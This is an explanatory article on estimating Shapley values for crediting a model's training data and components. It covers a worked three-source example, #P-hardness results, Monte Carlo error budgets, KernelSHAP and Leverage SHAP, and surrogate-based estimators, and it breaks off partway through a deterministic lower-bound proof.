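# Can Shapley approximations with guaranteed error replace Monte Carlo sampling for crediting a model's training data and components?

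## What is a Shapley value, and why does computing one cost so much?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint result among the parts that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might split the proceeds. Economists have since used it to divide costs, and political scientists have used it to measure how much real power each voter has in a council or parliament. In machine learning, the parts are usually pieces of a system. A company may want to know how much each supplier of training data contributed to a model's accuracy, or a researcher may want to know which units inside a network its answers depend on.

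Each added part doubles the number of measurements an exact calculation needs, so practitioners estimate Shapley values by random sampling (Monte Carlo), and their estimates vary slightly between runs. Since 2025, researchers have published methods that guarantee a maximum error in advance without random sampling, but most are designed to explain a model's output in terms of its input features. Whether they can replace Monte Carlo sampling for crediting training data and components depends on what the Shapley value averages and what a single measurement involves.

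### The definition

A *player* is one of the parts that share the credit. A *coalition* is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set, taken as present while the rest are absent. A *value function* v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. Papers on data often call this function the "utility". The players and the value function together make up a *game*. The *marginal contribution* of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in value when i joins S.

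How much a player adds depends on which other players are present, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over every possible set of the others. The simpler leave-one-out score measures only how much is lost when one player is removed from the full set, which fails when players can substitute for each other. If a training set contains the same collection of documents twice, removing either copy does no harm, so both score zero, even if losing both would ruin the model. Players can also depend on each other. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) describes two neurons that improve a network when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is present.

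With N for the set of all n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The factorials give each coalition size, from 0 to n − 1, the same total weight of 1/n, and split that weight equally among the coalitions of that size.

An equivalent form runs over orders of joining:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders, where P is the set of players ahead of i in the order.

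*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives both forms and illustrates the second with a buyer who collects users' data in random order and credits each user with the improvement their data brings when it arrives. The two forms agree because exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! orders place the members of S, and nobody else, ahead of i. Permutation sampling, the basic Monte Carlo method, averages over a sample of the n! possible orders instead of all of them.

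The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gain over having no players at all.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a player that never changes any coalition's value gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of other value functions, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values under those.

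The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* presents the formula as the unique solution to Shapley's own, slightly more compact list. Efficiency fixes the scale. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, omit it from their conditions for valuing data, so those conditions determine the formula only up to a constant multiplier, which fixes the ratios between players' values but not the amounts. Linearity is useful in practice because accuracy on a test set is an average over test questions, so one can compute each player's value for each question and then average.

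The axioms constrain how to divide a game's value, but not which value function to choose. Two reasonable choices can give the same player quite different credit.

### A worked example

A classifier can be trained on any combination of three data sources, A, B and C. With no data, it guesses and gets 50% of test cases right. Trained on A alone it gets 70%, on B alone 60%, and on C alone 60%. A and B together give 80%, A and C 75%, B and C 60%, and all three 80%. The sources can be added in six different orders, and each row below shows how much accuracy rises as each source is added.

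| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 19.17 | 6.67 | 4.17 |

The three averages sum to 30 points (up to rounding), which is the increase from 50% to 80%. The subset form gives the same answer. It weights A's contribution by 1/3 when A joins the empty coalition, 1/6 when it joins B alone, 1/6 when it joins C alone, and 1/3 when it joins B and C together, so A's value is 20/3 + 20/6 + 15/6 + 20/3 = 19.17.

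B and C each add ten points on their own, and neither adds anything to the other, but B adds ten points to A while C adds only five. Leave-one-out would have scored A, B and C at 20, 5 and 0, for a total of 25. Five points of the improvement would go uncredited, and the supplier of C would get no credit for data that raises accuracy in three of the six orders.

Filling in the table took eight accuracy figures, one per coalition, and those eight were enough to calculate the Shapley values of all three players. With n players there are 2ⁿ coalitions, so an exact calculation needs 2ⁿ accuracy figures. It doesn't need a new figure for every step of the n! orders, because the orders share the same coalitions.

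### What one evaluation costs

An *evaluation* is one computation of the value function for a coalition. The compute it takes varies greatly between uses of the Shapley value in machine learning, because "absent" means something different in each.

When the players are training examples, evaluating a coalition means training a fresh model on only those examples and scoring it on held-out data. Ghorbani and Zou fix the training set, learning algorithm and performance score, and stress that a data point's value depends on all three. In one experiment, the players were 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database, and the model was a logistic regression predicting breast or skin cancer. Logistic regressions train quickly, but 1,000 players can form 2^1000 coalitions, a number with 302 digits. Some learning algorithms require less computation. Jia and colleagues point out that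 if a model can be updated with one more example without retraining from scratch, a single pass through the training set gives every example's marginal contribution for one joining order.

When the players are whole data sources, there are fewer of them and each is larger. Evaluating a coalition still means training a model, now on only the sources in that coalition. In the same study, Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 health centres across the UK as the players and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict three cancers. Twenty-two players have 4,194,304 coalitions. At one second per forest, measuring all of them would take about seven weeks for each disease, which is slow but possible. One centre, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value for colon cancer, meaning that on average its patients' data made the model worse. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this is because age,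 the strongest predictor elsewhere, did not differ significantly there between healthy and diagnosed patients.

Each evaluation takes less computation for components than for training data, because the model is already trained and the experimenter only has to switch off, or *ablate*, the absent components. In *Neuron Shapley*, the players were the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Ghorbani and Zou replaced an absent filter's output with its average over a set of validation images, which blocks the information passing through the filter but keeps the typical signal level. They then ran test images through the network without retraining it, because even light fine-tuning for every coalition would have taken too much computation. So v(S) is the score of a damaged network, and a smaller network trained from the outset without the missing filters might score quite differently.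 Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the same idea to a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight "experts", sub-networks among which a router divides the work, and the 256 experts were the players.

The table converts the number of coalitions into time on one machine, assuming for illustration that a training run takes an hour and a forward evaluation takes a tenth of a second. Training a large language model takes far longer than an hour, and testing a network on thousands of inputs can take much more than a tenth of a second.

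| Players | Coalitions | At one hour each (training run) | At 0.1 seconds each (forward pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 43 days | under 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 120 years | 29 hours |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 10²⁶ years | about 4 × 10²¹ years |

Exact computation is often feasible for ten players. Someone crediting ten data sources with a small model can run all 1,024 trainings in parallel, and someone studying ten attention heads (the units a language model uses to relate one word to another) can run the 1,024 forward passes within minutes. With twenty players, one machine can still handle the forward passes, but the training runs need a large cluster. With a hundred players, neither is feasible, since even a billion evaluations per second would take some 40 trillion years. Faster hardware helps very little because a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more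 players in the same time.

### Is there a shortcut?

A Shapley value defined by an exponential sum can still be easy to compute, because for some games the sum reduces to a short formula. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied a game in which the players are cities and a coalition's value is the total income from the highways linking its members. Each highway is a small game between two symmetric players, so each city gets half the highway's income. By linearity, a city's Shapley value is half the total income from the highways that touch it, which takes only simple addition to compute.

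Other games are unlikely to simplify this way. In a weighted majority game, each player has a whole-number weight, and a coalition has value 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved that computing the Shapley value of such games is #P-complete. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for counting the solutions of every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. It is #P-complete if it is also one of these counting problems. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows as a polynomial of the input size, and most computer scientists expect that no fast algorithm exists for #P-complete problems.

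The proof starts with a list of whole numbers with total M. Counting the subsets that add up to exactly M/2 is known to be #P-complete, even when all those subsets have the same size. Each number becomes the weight of a player, and one extra player has weight 1. The extra player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if that coalition weighs exactly M/2. When the subsets all have the same size, the extra player's Shapley value is the number of subsets multiplied by a known constant, so anyone who can compute the value can count the subsets.

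For input features, the standard method is SHAP, which treats the features of one input as players. Present features keep their actual values, and the value function averages the model's output over the absent ones. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) showed that when the features are statistically independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. They proved this by computing that average under n + 1 shifted distributions, then solving a system of linear equations for the sums over coalitions of each size. SHAP values can therefore be computed efficiently for linear regression, decision trees and random forests, but computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations (smooth S-shaped response curves). When the averages are taken over an actual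 dataset, whose features are seldom independent, the problem is #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its inputs.

Neither theorem is about training sets or neurons, but the hardness carries over to the general problem, because a method that quickly computed exact Shapley values for any value function would also have to do so for weighted majority games. A more basic obstacle is that each training run gives the value of one coalition, not a formula for the value function. Every coalition has a positive weight in the Shapley sum, so if even one is unmeasured, the Shapley value could be anything without further knowledge of the game.

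These are worst-case results, so some Shapley values may still be efficient to compute. Bhagat, Kim and colleagues (2014) note that dynamic programming works even for weighted majority games when the weights are small. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that #P-hardness for neural networks does not settle whether a particular Shapley value can be computed efficiently in practice. For training data and model components, much therefore depends on whether their value functions have structure that an algorithm could exploit.

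### Exact, probably close, guaranteed close

Claims about Shapley methods often fail to distinguish three kinds of result. In the example, the exact value of source A is 115/6, or about 19.17, and computing it required all eight accuracies.

An estimate that is *probably close* lies within a tolerance ε of the true value, except with a failure probability of at most δ. Suppose an analyst draws one of the six orders at random and uses what A adds in that order as the estimate. A adds 20 in five orders and 15 in the sixth, so the estimate is within one point of the true value with probability 5/6. Averaging over more independent draws makes a large error less likely but never impossible, and the analyst can't tell from the output whether one has occurred. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2008), in *Approximating Power Indices*, call such results "probably approximately correct", and Jia and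 colleagues call them (ε, δ)-approximations.

A *guaranteed* approximation has δ = 0. Suppose nobody has trained a model on A and C together, but the other seven accuracies are known, and so is the fact that adding a source never lowers accuracy. The missing accuracy must then lie between 70 (A alone) and 80 (all three), which puts A's value between 18.33 and 20. An analyst who reports the midpoint is off by at most 0.83. Here the midpoint happens to equal the true value. Such a bound is a *certificate*, meaning that one can compute it without knowing the true Shapley value. The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that adding a source never lowers accuracy. If A and C clashed, and a model trained on both scored only 40%, A's value would be 13.33, which is outside the interval.

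*Verified SHAP* produces guaranteed intervals of this kind for neural networks. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) call a computation ε-exact if its error is at most ε for every player. Despite the name, an ε-exact value is exact only when ε is zero. They compute ε-exact values for product games, in which a coalition's value is the product of one factor per player.

A guarantee can also be true but of little use. Jia and colleagues list one method with δ = 0 for training data, which divides the total equally among all examples. Equal shares are provably close to the true values when removing any single example barely changes the learning algorithm's output. But they don't rank the examples, so a buyer couldn't use them to find the best or worst ones.

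## How accurate is Monte Carlo sampling, and what does accuracy cost?

Permutation sampling works from a random sample of joining orders, much as a pollster estimates the opinion of millions of voters from a few thousand. Shapley himself, with Irwin Mann, proposed such a simulation for voting games. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give permutation sampling for general games in a few lines:

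1. Set every player's running total to zero.
2. Draw one of the n! orders uniformly at random.
3. Start from the empty coalition, add the players one by one in that order, and evaluate the coalition after each addition.
4. Add each player's marginal contribution to that player's total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are m orders, then divide the totals by m.

One order requires n evaluations and yields one marginal contribution for each of the n players. The contributions within an order add up to v(N) − v(∅), because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The estimates therefore satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly, even after a single order.

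Monte Carlo sampling is unbiased, meaning that its expected estimate equals the true value. All orders are equally likely, so player i's expected marginal contribution in one random order is its average over all n! orders, which is φᵢ by definition. Averaging m independent draws keeps that expected value and reduces the variance from σᵢ² to σᵢ²/m, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contributions across orders.

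In the example with three data sources, source C adds 0, 5 or 10 points depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. After 100 random orders, the estimate for C is typically off by 0.45 points. Halving that error takes 400 orders, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000.

### A budget that works for every game

The variance formula describes typical errors, and it needs σᵢ, which the analyst doesn't know beforehand. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range R, the distance between the smallest and the largest possible marginal contribution. For the average of m independent draws,

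P(|φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/R²).

Maleki and colleagues solve this for m, which gives a budget of R² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders for one player. To cover all n players, one adds up their failure probabilities. The sum bounds the chance that at least one estimate misses, even though the players share the same random orders and their errors are correlated. Setting 2n exp(−2mε²/R²) equal to δ gives

m = R² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

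*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) states the same bound, solved for the error instead of the budget.

Suppose 100 players share credit for a model's accuracy, and the analyst wants every estimate within one percentage point of its true value with 95% probability. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and R = 2. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4 × ln(4,000)/0.0002, or about 166,000 orders. At 100 evaluations per order, that is 16.6 million evaluations. One machine would take 19 days if each evaluation were a forward pass lasting a tenth of a second, and about 1,900 years if each were a training run lasting an hour.

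The number of orders needed hardly depends on the number of players. With 10,000 players it rises only to 258,000, though each order is a hundred times longer. The tolerance matters far more, and one percentage point is coarse here. The values of the 100 players sum to at most 1, so the average value is at most 0.01, no larger than the permitted error. Ranking typical players would take roughly ε = 0.001, which requires a hundred times as many orders.

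### Why far fewer orders usually suffice

Practitioners seldom draw anywhere near this many samples. Suppose a player's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the average of m draws follows a normal distribution, it falls within 1.96 × 0.05/√m of the true value 95% of the time. That margin is 0.01 when m is about 96.

The Hoeffding budget is about 1,700 times the budget from the normal approximation. A factor of 2.2 comes from covering all 100 players at once instead of one, and a factor of 1.9 comes from using Hoeffding's exponential bound instead of the normal curve. The remaining factor of 400 comes from using the range instead of the standard deviation. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for the worst population with range 2, in which every contribution is −1 or 1 and the standard deviation is 1. That is 20 times the assumed 0.05, and the number of orders needed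 grows with the square of the standard deviation.

In one such game, a coalition is worth 1 if it has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise, so every player who joins contributes either 1 or −1. With 100 players, all the Shapley values are zero, and even the normal approximation requires about 38,000 orders. Without using the structure of the game, we therefore can't guarantee the same accuracy with many fewer orders than Hoeffding's bound requires.

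Games built from training data tend to be much easier to sample accurately than the worst case. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) compares estimators on a synthetic model and finds that the error of permutation sampling falls faster than the worst-case variance predicts. In a random order, most players join a coalition that is already large, so adding one changes its value little.

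Using 96 orders does not guarantee the error bound, because the normal curve describes the average only in the limit of infinitely many draws. At any finite m there is a further error, whose size depends on the unknown distribution of the marginal contributions. Maleki and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis, by Castro, Gómez and Tejada, for essentially treating a sample size based on the normal curve as a guarantee. For example, in a majority vote among 50 equal players, a player contributes 1 when exactly 25 others have joined before it and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/50, or 0.02. There is a 14% chance that a sample of 96 orders contains none in which that player is decisive. The analyst then computes a standard deviation of zero and reports a value of zero with a margin of zero, when the true error is 0.02.

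If the analyst has a proven upper bound σ² on the variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that σ²/(δε²) orders are enough. For one player with σ = 0.05, that is 500 orders, compared with 74,000 from Hoeffding's inequality. A standard deviation measured on the sample can't replace the proven bound, as the vote example shows.

### Getting more out of each evaluation

*Stratified sampling* removes the variance caused by differences between coalition sizes. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the analyst can estimate a player's average contribution at each size separately and then average the n results. In the majority vote, one sample from each of the 50 sizes gives 1/50 exactly. Maleki and colleagues also work out how to split a fixed number of samples among the sizes. If a coalition's value lies between two multiples of its size, contributions to coalitions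 of size k have a range proportional to at most k + 1, and the best split gives that size a share proportional to (k + 1)^(2/3). However, each separately sampled contribution takes two evaluations and serves only one player, while a walk through an order needs only one evaluation per contribution.

Ghorbani and Zou used another method for training data in 2019, called *truncated Monte Carlo*. They added examples in random order as usual, but stopped training once the coalition's score came within a set tolerance of the full model's score, and recorded a contribution of zero for the remaining examples. If accuracy levels off after 100 of 1,000 examples, an order takes about 100 training runs instead of 1,000.

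This saving introduces a bias that sampling more orders cannot remove. If adding data never lowers the score, the skipped contributions are non-negative and sum to at most the tolerance, so each player's bias is also at most the tolerance. If adding data can lower the score, large gains and losses among the players not yet added may cancel, and the method records zero for all of them. An analyst looking for harmful examples should therefore be wary of this method.

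Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, stop sampling differences altogether. They write the Shapley value as

φᵢ = (average value of coalitions with i) − (average value of coalitions without i),

where both averages use the Shapley weights. Their algorithm, SVARM, repeatedly draws two coalitions. The value of one updates the "with" average of all its members, and the value of the other updates the "without" average of everyone outside it. A single evaluation can thus inform dozens of players. To keep the estimates unbiased, the authors draw the coalitions from two specially weighted distributions over sizes.

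With T evaluations, permutation sampling has variance nσᵢ²/T, where n is the number of players and σᵢ² is the variance of player i's marginal contributions. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that SVARM's variance is at most 2Hₙ/(T − 2n) times the sum of two variances of coalition values, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like the logarithm of n. For 100 players, 2Hₙ is only 10.4, compared with the factor of 100 for permutation sampling. But coalition values usually vary much more than marginal contributions do. If marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, SVARM's bound is lower than permutation sampling's variance only when coalition values have a standard deviation below about 0.11. Model accuracy can easily vary more than that between small and large training sets. A refined version, Stratified SVARM, reduces this problem by keeping separate averages for each coalition size.

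### Shapley values as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, also uses each evaluation for all players. It relies on a different characterisation of the Shapley value. Approximate the game by a linear function that gives each player a fixed number of points and predicts a coalition's value as v(∅) plus its members' points. Require the points of all players to add up to v(N) − v(∅), and choose them to minimise the squared prediction errors, where a coalition of size s has weight

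w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The best-fitting points are exactly the Shapley values, however non-linear the game is. With three data sources, the six coalitions of size one and two all have the same weight. An ordinary least-squares fit to their accuracies, with the points constrained to add up to 30, returns 19.17, 6.67 and 4.17, the same values as the six orders of joining.

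The full regression has 2ⁿ − 2 rows, one for each coalition except the empty and the full one. KernelSHAP samples rows in proportion to w and solves the smaller problem. This worked well for years, but there was no proof of how accurate it was. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changes the sampling so that its accuracy can be proved. A row's *leverage score* measures how much the regression depends on that row because other rows can't replace it. Computing the scores normally requires going through the whole matrix, but Musco and Witter found a closed form for this regression, 1/C(n, s) for a coalition of size s. Sampling by leverage score therefore means picking a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability, then picking a random coalition of that size. KernelSHAP picks very small and very large coalitions more often than this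 method does.

Leverage SHAP needs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) evaluations to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible fit, with probability at least 1 − δ. The squared error of its estimates is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values. γ is the ratio of the part of the game that a linear function misses to the part it captures, so the guarantee weakens as the players interact more.

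In experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had roughly half the squared error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. On the dataset with the most players (101 input features), the mean relative squared error after 10n evaluations was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. A relative squared error of 0.014 means the vector of errors is about 12% as long as the vector of true values.

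Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, then proved the first finite-sample bounds for KernelSHAP itself. They also explain why unbiased variants of KernelSHAP tend to be less accurate than the original. The number of evaluations a regression estimator needs depends mainly on what the best linear fit leaves unexplained, while an unbiased estimator that skips the regression needs enough evaluations to estimate the whole game, including the linear part. The bounds for both kinds of estimator contain quantities that nobody can compute efficiently. They show how the error shrinks with more samples, but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, users can't put numbers into them, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a margin of error for a particular game.

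Much of the practical gain comes from *paired sampling*, in which the analyst evaluates each coalition together with its complement. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that pairing improves KernelSHAP and recovers the exact values when players interact only in pairs.

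*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains why. Any game splits into an even part, which gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and an odd part, which gives them opposite values. In the even part, a player's contribution to one coalition cancels its contribution to another, equally weighted coalition, so only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Paired sampling fits only the odd part, so the even part adds no noise.

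### One bound for all players together

The formula that gave 166,000 orders bounds each player's error separately and then adds up the failure probabilities. In *Adalina*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) instead bound the length of the whole error vector, which is the square root of the sum of squared errors. They use a vector concentration inequality that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which removes a factor of log n from earlier results.

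Their algorithm, Adalina, also reduces the variance as it runs. Adding a constant to every coalition's value changes no Shapley value, but it does change the variance of estimators that average coalition values. Adalina therefore keeps a running mean of the sampled values and subtracts it. It needs memory proportional to n, and its stated sample complexity is O((n/ε²) log(1/δ)). Li and colleagues also give the constants. If no coalition's value exceeds C in absolute size,

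36 n D C² ln(4/δ) / ε²

evaluations keep the length of the error vector below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the Shapley value, D is a constant that approaches π² as n grows, and it is about 8.1 for 100 players.

An analyst can compute this bound in advance. It is better than Hoeffding's bound for permutation sampling at limiting total error, but worse at limiting each player's error. Suppose accuracies lie between 0 and 1, and subtracting one half gives C = 0.5. Adalina then needs about 3.2 million evaluations to keep the error vector of 100 players shorter than 0.1 with 95% probability. The Hoeffding budget of 16.6 million gives the same guarantee, since 100 errors of at most 0.01 form a vector no longer than 0.1. But Adalina's theorem can guarantee that each separate error is below 0.01 only when the whole vector is shorter than 0.01, which takes 320 million evaluations.

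Li and colleagues tested Adalina on games with up to 3,072 players, using decision trees as the models. It performed consistently well on several relatives of the Shapley value. On the Shapley value itself, an unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes clearly more accurate than Adalina, probably because it subtracts an amount proportional to the coalition's size, which can follow the values more closely than a constant does.

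They also derive the exact condition under which paired sampling helps their unbiased estimator. Pairing always helps if the value function never changes sign, but it can make the estimates worse if the function takes both signs.

### Sampling only what a simple model misses

Subtracting a constant is the simplest case of a general method. Let g be a surrogate, a simpler game with the same players whose Shapley values are easy to compute. By linearity,

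φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g).

The analyst computes φ(g) exactly and uses random sampling only for the remainder v − g. If g approximates v closely, the remainder is small and so is its sampling error. If g approximates v poorly, the formula is still correct, but the variance does not fall and may even rise.

In the three-source example, B and C are substitutes when A is absent. We can therefore define a function g that starts at 50, adds 20 if A is present, and adds 10 if B or C or both are present. Its Shapley values follow directly from this definition. A gets 20, and B and C get 5 each because they are symmetric. g matches the measured accuracy of every coalition except A and C together, where g is 80 and the measured accuracy is 75.

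| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of the surrogate g | 20.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Shapley value of the remainder v − g | −0.83 | 1.67 | −0.83 |
| Sum | 19.17 | 6.67 | 4.17 |
| Variance per random order, sampling v | 3.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Variance per random order, sampling v − g | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

For C, sampling the remainder reaches the same accuracy with about a sixth of the orders. It doesn't help for A, because g credits A with 20 points in every order, and subtracting a constant from A's contributions doesn't change how much they vary. For the same reason, a purely additive surrogate never helps permutation sampling, though it does help estimators that average whole coalition values, such as SVARM, because their variance depends on the size of v − g.

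Statisticians call this kind of correction a *control variate*. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, apply it to input features, using a Taylor expansion of the model as the surrogate. They estimate the Shapley values of both games from the same random coalitions, look up the surrogate's true values, and correct the model's estimate by a multiple c of the surrogate's known error:

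φ̂(v) − c × [φ̂(g) − φ(g)].

With c = 1, this is the formula above. The best choice of c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance. Removing 90%, the largest reduction that Goldwasser and Hooker report, requires a correlation of about 0.95. The estimate is unbiased for any c fixed in advance.

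Other researchers fit a surrogate game to the sampled coalitions and use the surrogate's Shapley values as the estimate. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, fit a game in which at most k players interact at once. With k = 3, their method, SVAkADD, did best on most of their feature-explanation tasks, which had 9 to 14 players, and it was competitive with KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM. With 100 players, however, a 2-additive game has 5,050 parameters and a 3-additive one has 166,750, and the fit needs at least about that many evaluated coalitions. Pelegrina and colleagues prove for k up to 3 that the result is exact once every coalition has been measured, even if the real game isn't k-additive, but they prove nothing about the error when only some coalitions have been measured.

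*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lets the user choose which groups of players may interact. It fits a polynomial with one coefficient per player and one per chosen group, then divides each group's coefficient equally among its members. In the example, g has coefficients 20, 10 and 10 for the players and −10 for the pair B and C, so B and C each get 10 − 5 = 5. PolySHAP is also exact once the sample contains every coalition, whichever groups the user picks.

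Fumagalli and colleagues prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairs of players included. PolySHAP therefore improves on it only when it also includes groups of three or more. Adding groups of three clearly improved accuracy on several games with 8 to 30 players. With 60 or more players, the budget of at most 20,000 evaluations was enough to include only a few of the possible triples, and the gains were modest.

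Both SVAkADD and PolySHAP are consistent, meaning their error disappears as the sample grows to include every coalition. At a realistic budget, neither is unbiased in general, because both leave out the remainder's Shapley values. If the surrogate is within η of the true value for every coalition, the bound in *Shapley Context Pruning* implies that this omission causes an error of at most 2η per player.

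*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines a surrogate model with Monte Carlo sampling. The surrogate is either a linear function or a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, so its Shapley values are quick to compute. The method then samples coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the original function and the surrogate, using each sample in every player's estimate.

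The hybrid is unbiased if the estimator for the remainder is unbiased and the coalitions used to correct the surrogate were not also used to fit it. Decision trees fit their training points too closely, so the remainder looks smaller on those coalitions than it is elsewhere. Reusing them makes the correction too small and leaves the estimate too close to φ(g). Witter and colleagues avoid this by *cross-fitting*. They split the sample into ten parts, fit the surrogate on nine, measure the remainder on the tenth, rotate through all ten parts and average the results. Reusing coalitions is faster and still consistent, but with trees the error was typically 1.8 times as large. With a linear surrogate, reuse makes the correction zero, and the method becomes Leverage SHAP.

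They compared the methods on eight datasets with a budget of 40 evaluations per player:

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Length of the error vector relative to the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP (optimised) | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Hybrid, linear surrogate | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Hybrid, tree surrogate | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

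The tree hybrid's squared error is one-eleventh of permutation sampling's. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, permutation sampling would need about 11 times as many to match the hybrid. With fewer evaluations, there is too little data to fit the hybrid's trees well, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

Forty evaluations per player would be practical in some of the applications to data and components. The 22 health centres would need 880 trained forests instead of 4.2 million, and Mixtral's 256 experts would need 10,240 tests of the network with experts disabled. But this benchmark's players were input features, and for the datasets with 30 or more of them the model was a random forest, which a tree surrogate is well suited to imitate. Fumagalli and colleagues noted the same advantage in their own tests, and found that the tree hybrid did poorly on a synthetic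 game with 60 players. A value function that retrains a model for every coalition may be harder to fit, especially if two training runs on the same data give different scores.

A good fit also doesn't by itself reduce the Hoeffding budget, which depends on the range of the remainder's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ coalitions. A sample can't rule out a large surrogate error at a coalition nobody has evaluated. If someone could prove that the surrogate is never off by more than 0.05, the remainder's marginal contributions would lie between −0.1 and 0.1. That would cut the range from 2 to 0.2, and the evaluations needed for 100 players from 16.6 million to about 166,000.

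## Can a deterministic method match sampling when nothing is known about the game?

A deterministic method makes no random choices, so any guarantee it gives has no failure probability δ, unlike a guarantee from sampling. But if the analyst knows only the coalition values evaluated so far, a deterministic guarantee can take exponentially many evaluations where sampling takes a few thousand.

### Why skipped coalitions matter

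Bachrach and colleagues proved this in 2008 for the *Banzhaf index*, a close relative of the Shapley value. A player's Banzhaf index is its average marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other players, with equal weight on every coalition, whereas the Shapley value puts equal weight on every coalition size. In the example with three data sources, A adds 20, 20, 15 and 20 points to the four coalitions of the others, so its Banzhaf index is 18.75 and its Shapley value is 19.17.

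They prove that, for some constant c, any deterministic algorithm that computes the index with error below c/√n needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n evaluations. Sampling needs only polynomially many evaluations to reduce the error to one over any polynomial in n, such as 1/n or 1/n².

The proof compares two games that the algorithm cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 101 players and we want the index of player i. In the *null game*, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains at least 51 of the other 100 players, and 0 otherwise. Adding i never changes a coalition's value, so its index is 0. The *hidden game* is the same, except that half of the roughly 10²⁹ coalitions made up of i and exactly 50 others are worth 1 instead of 0. Since 8% of all coalitions of the other 100 players have exactly 50 members, adding i changes the value in 4% of cases, and its index is 0.04.

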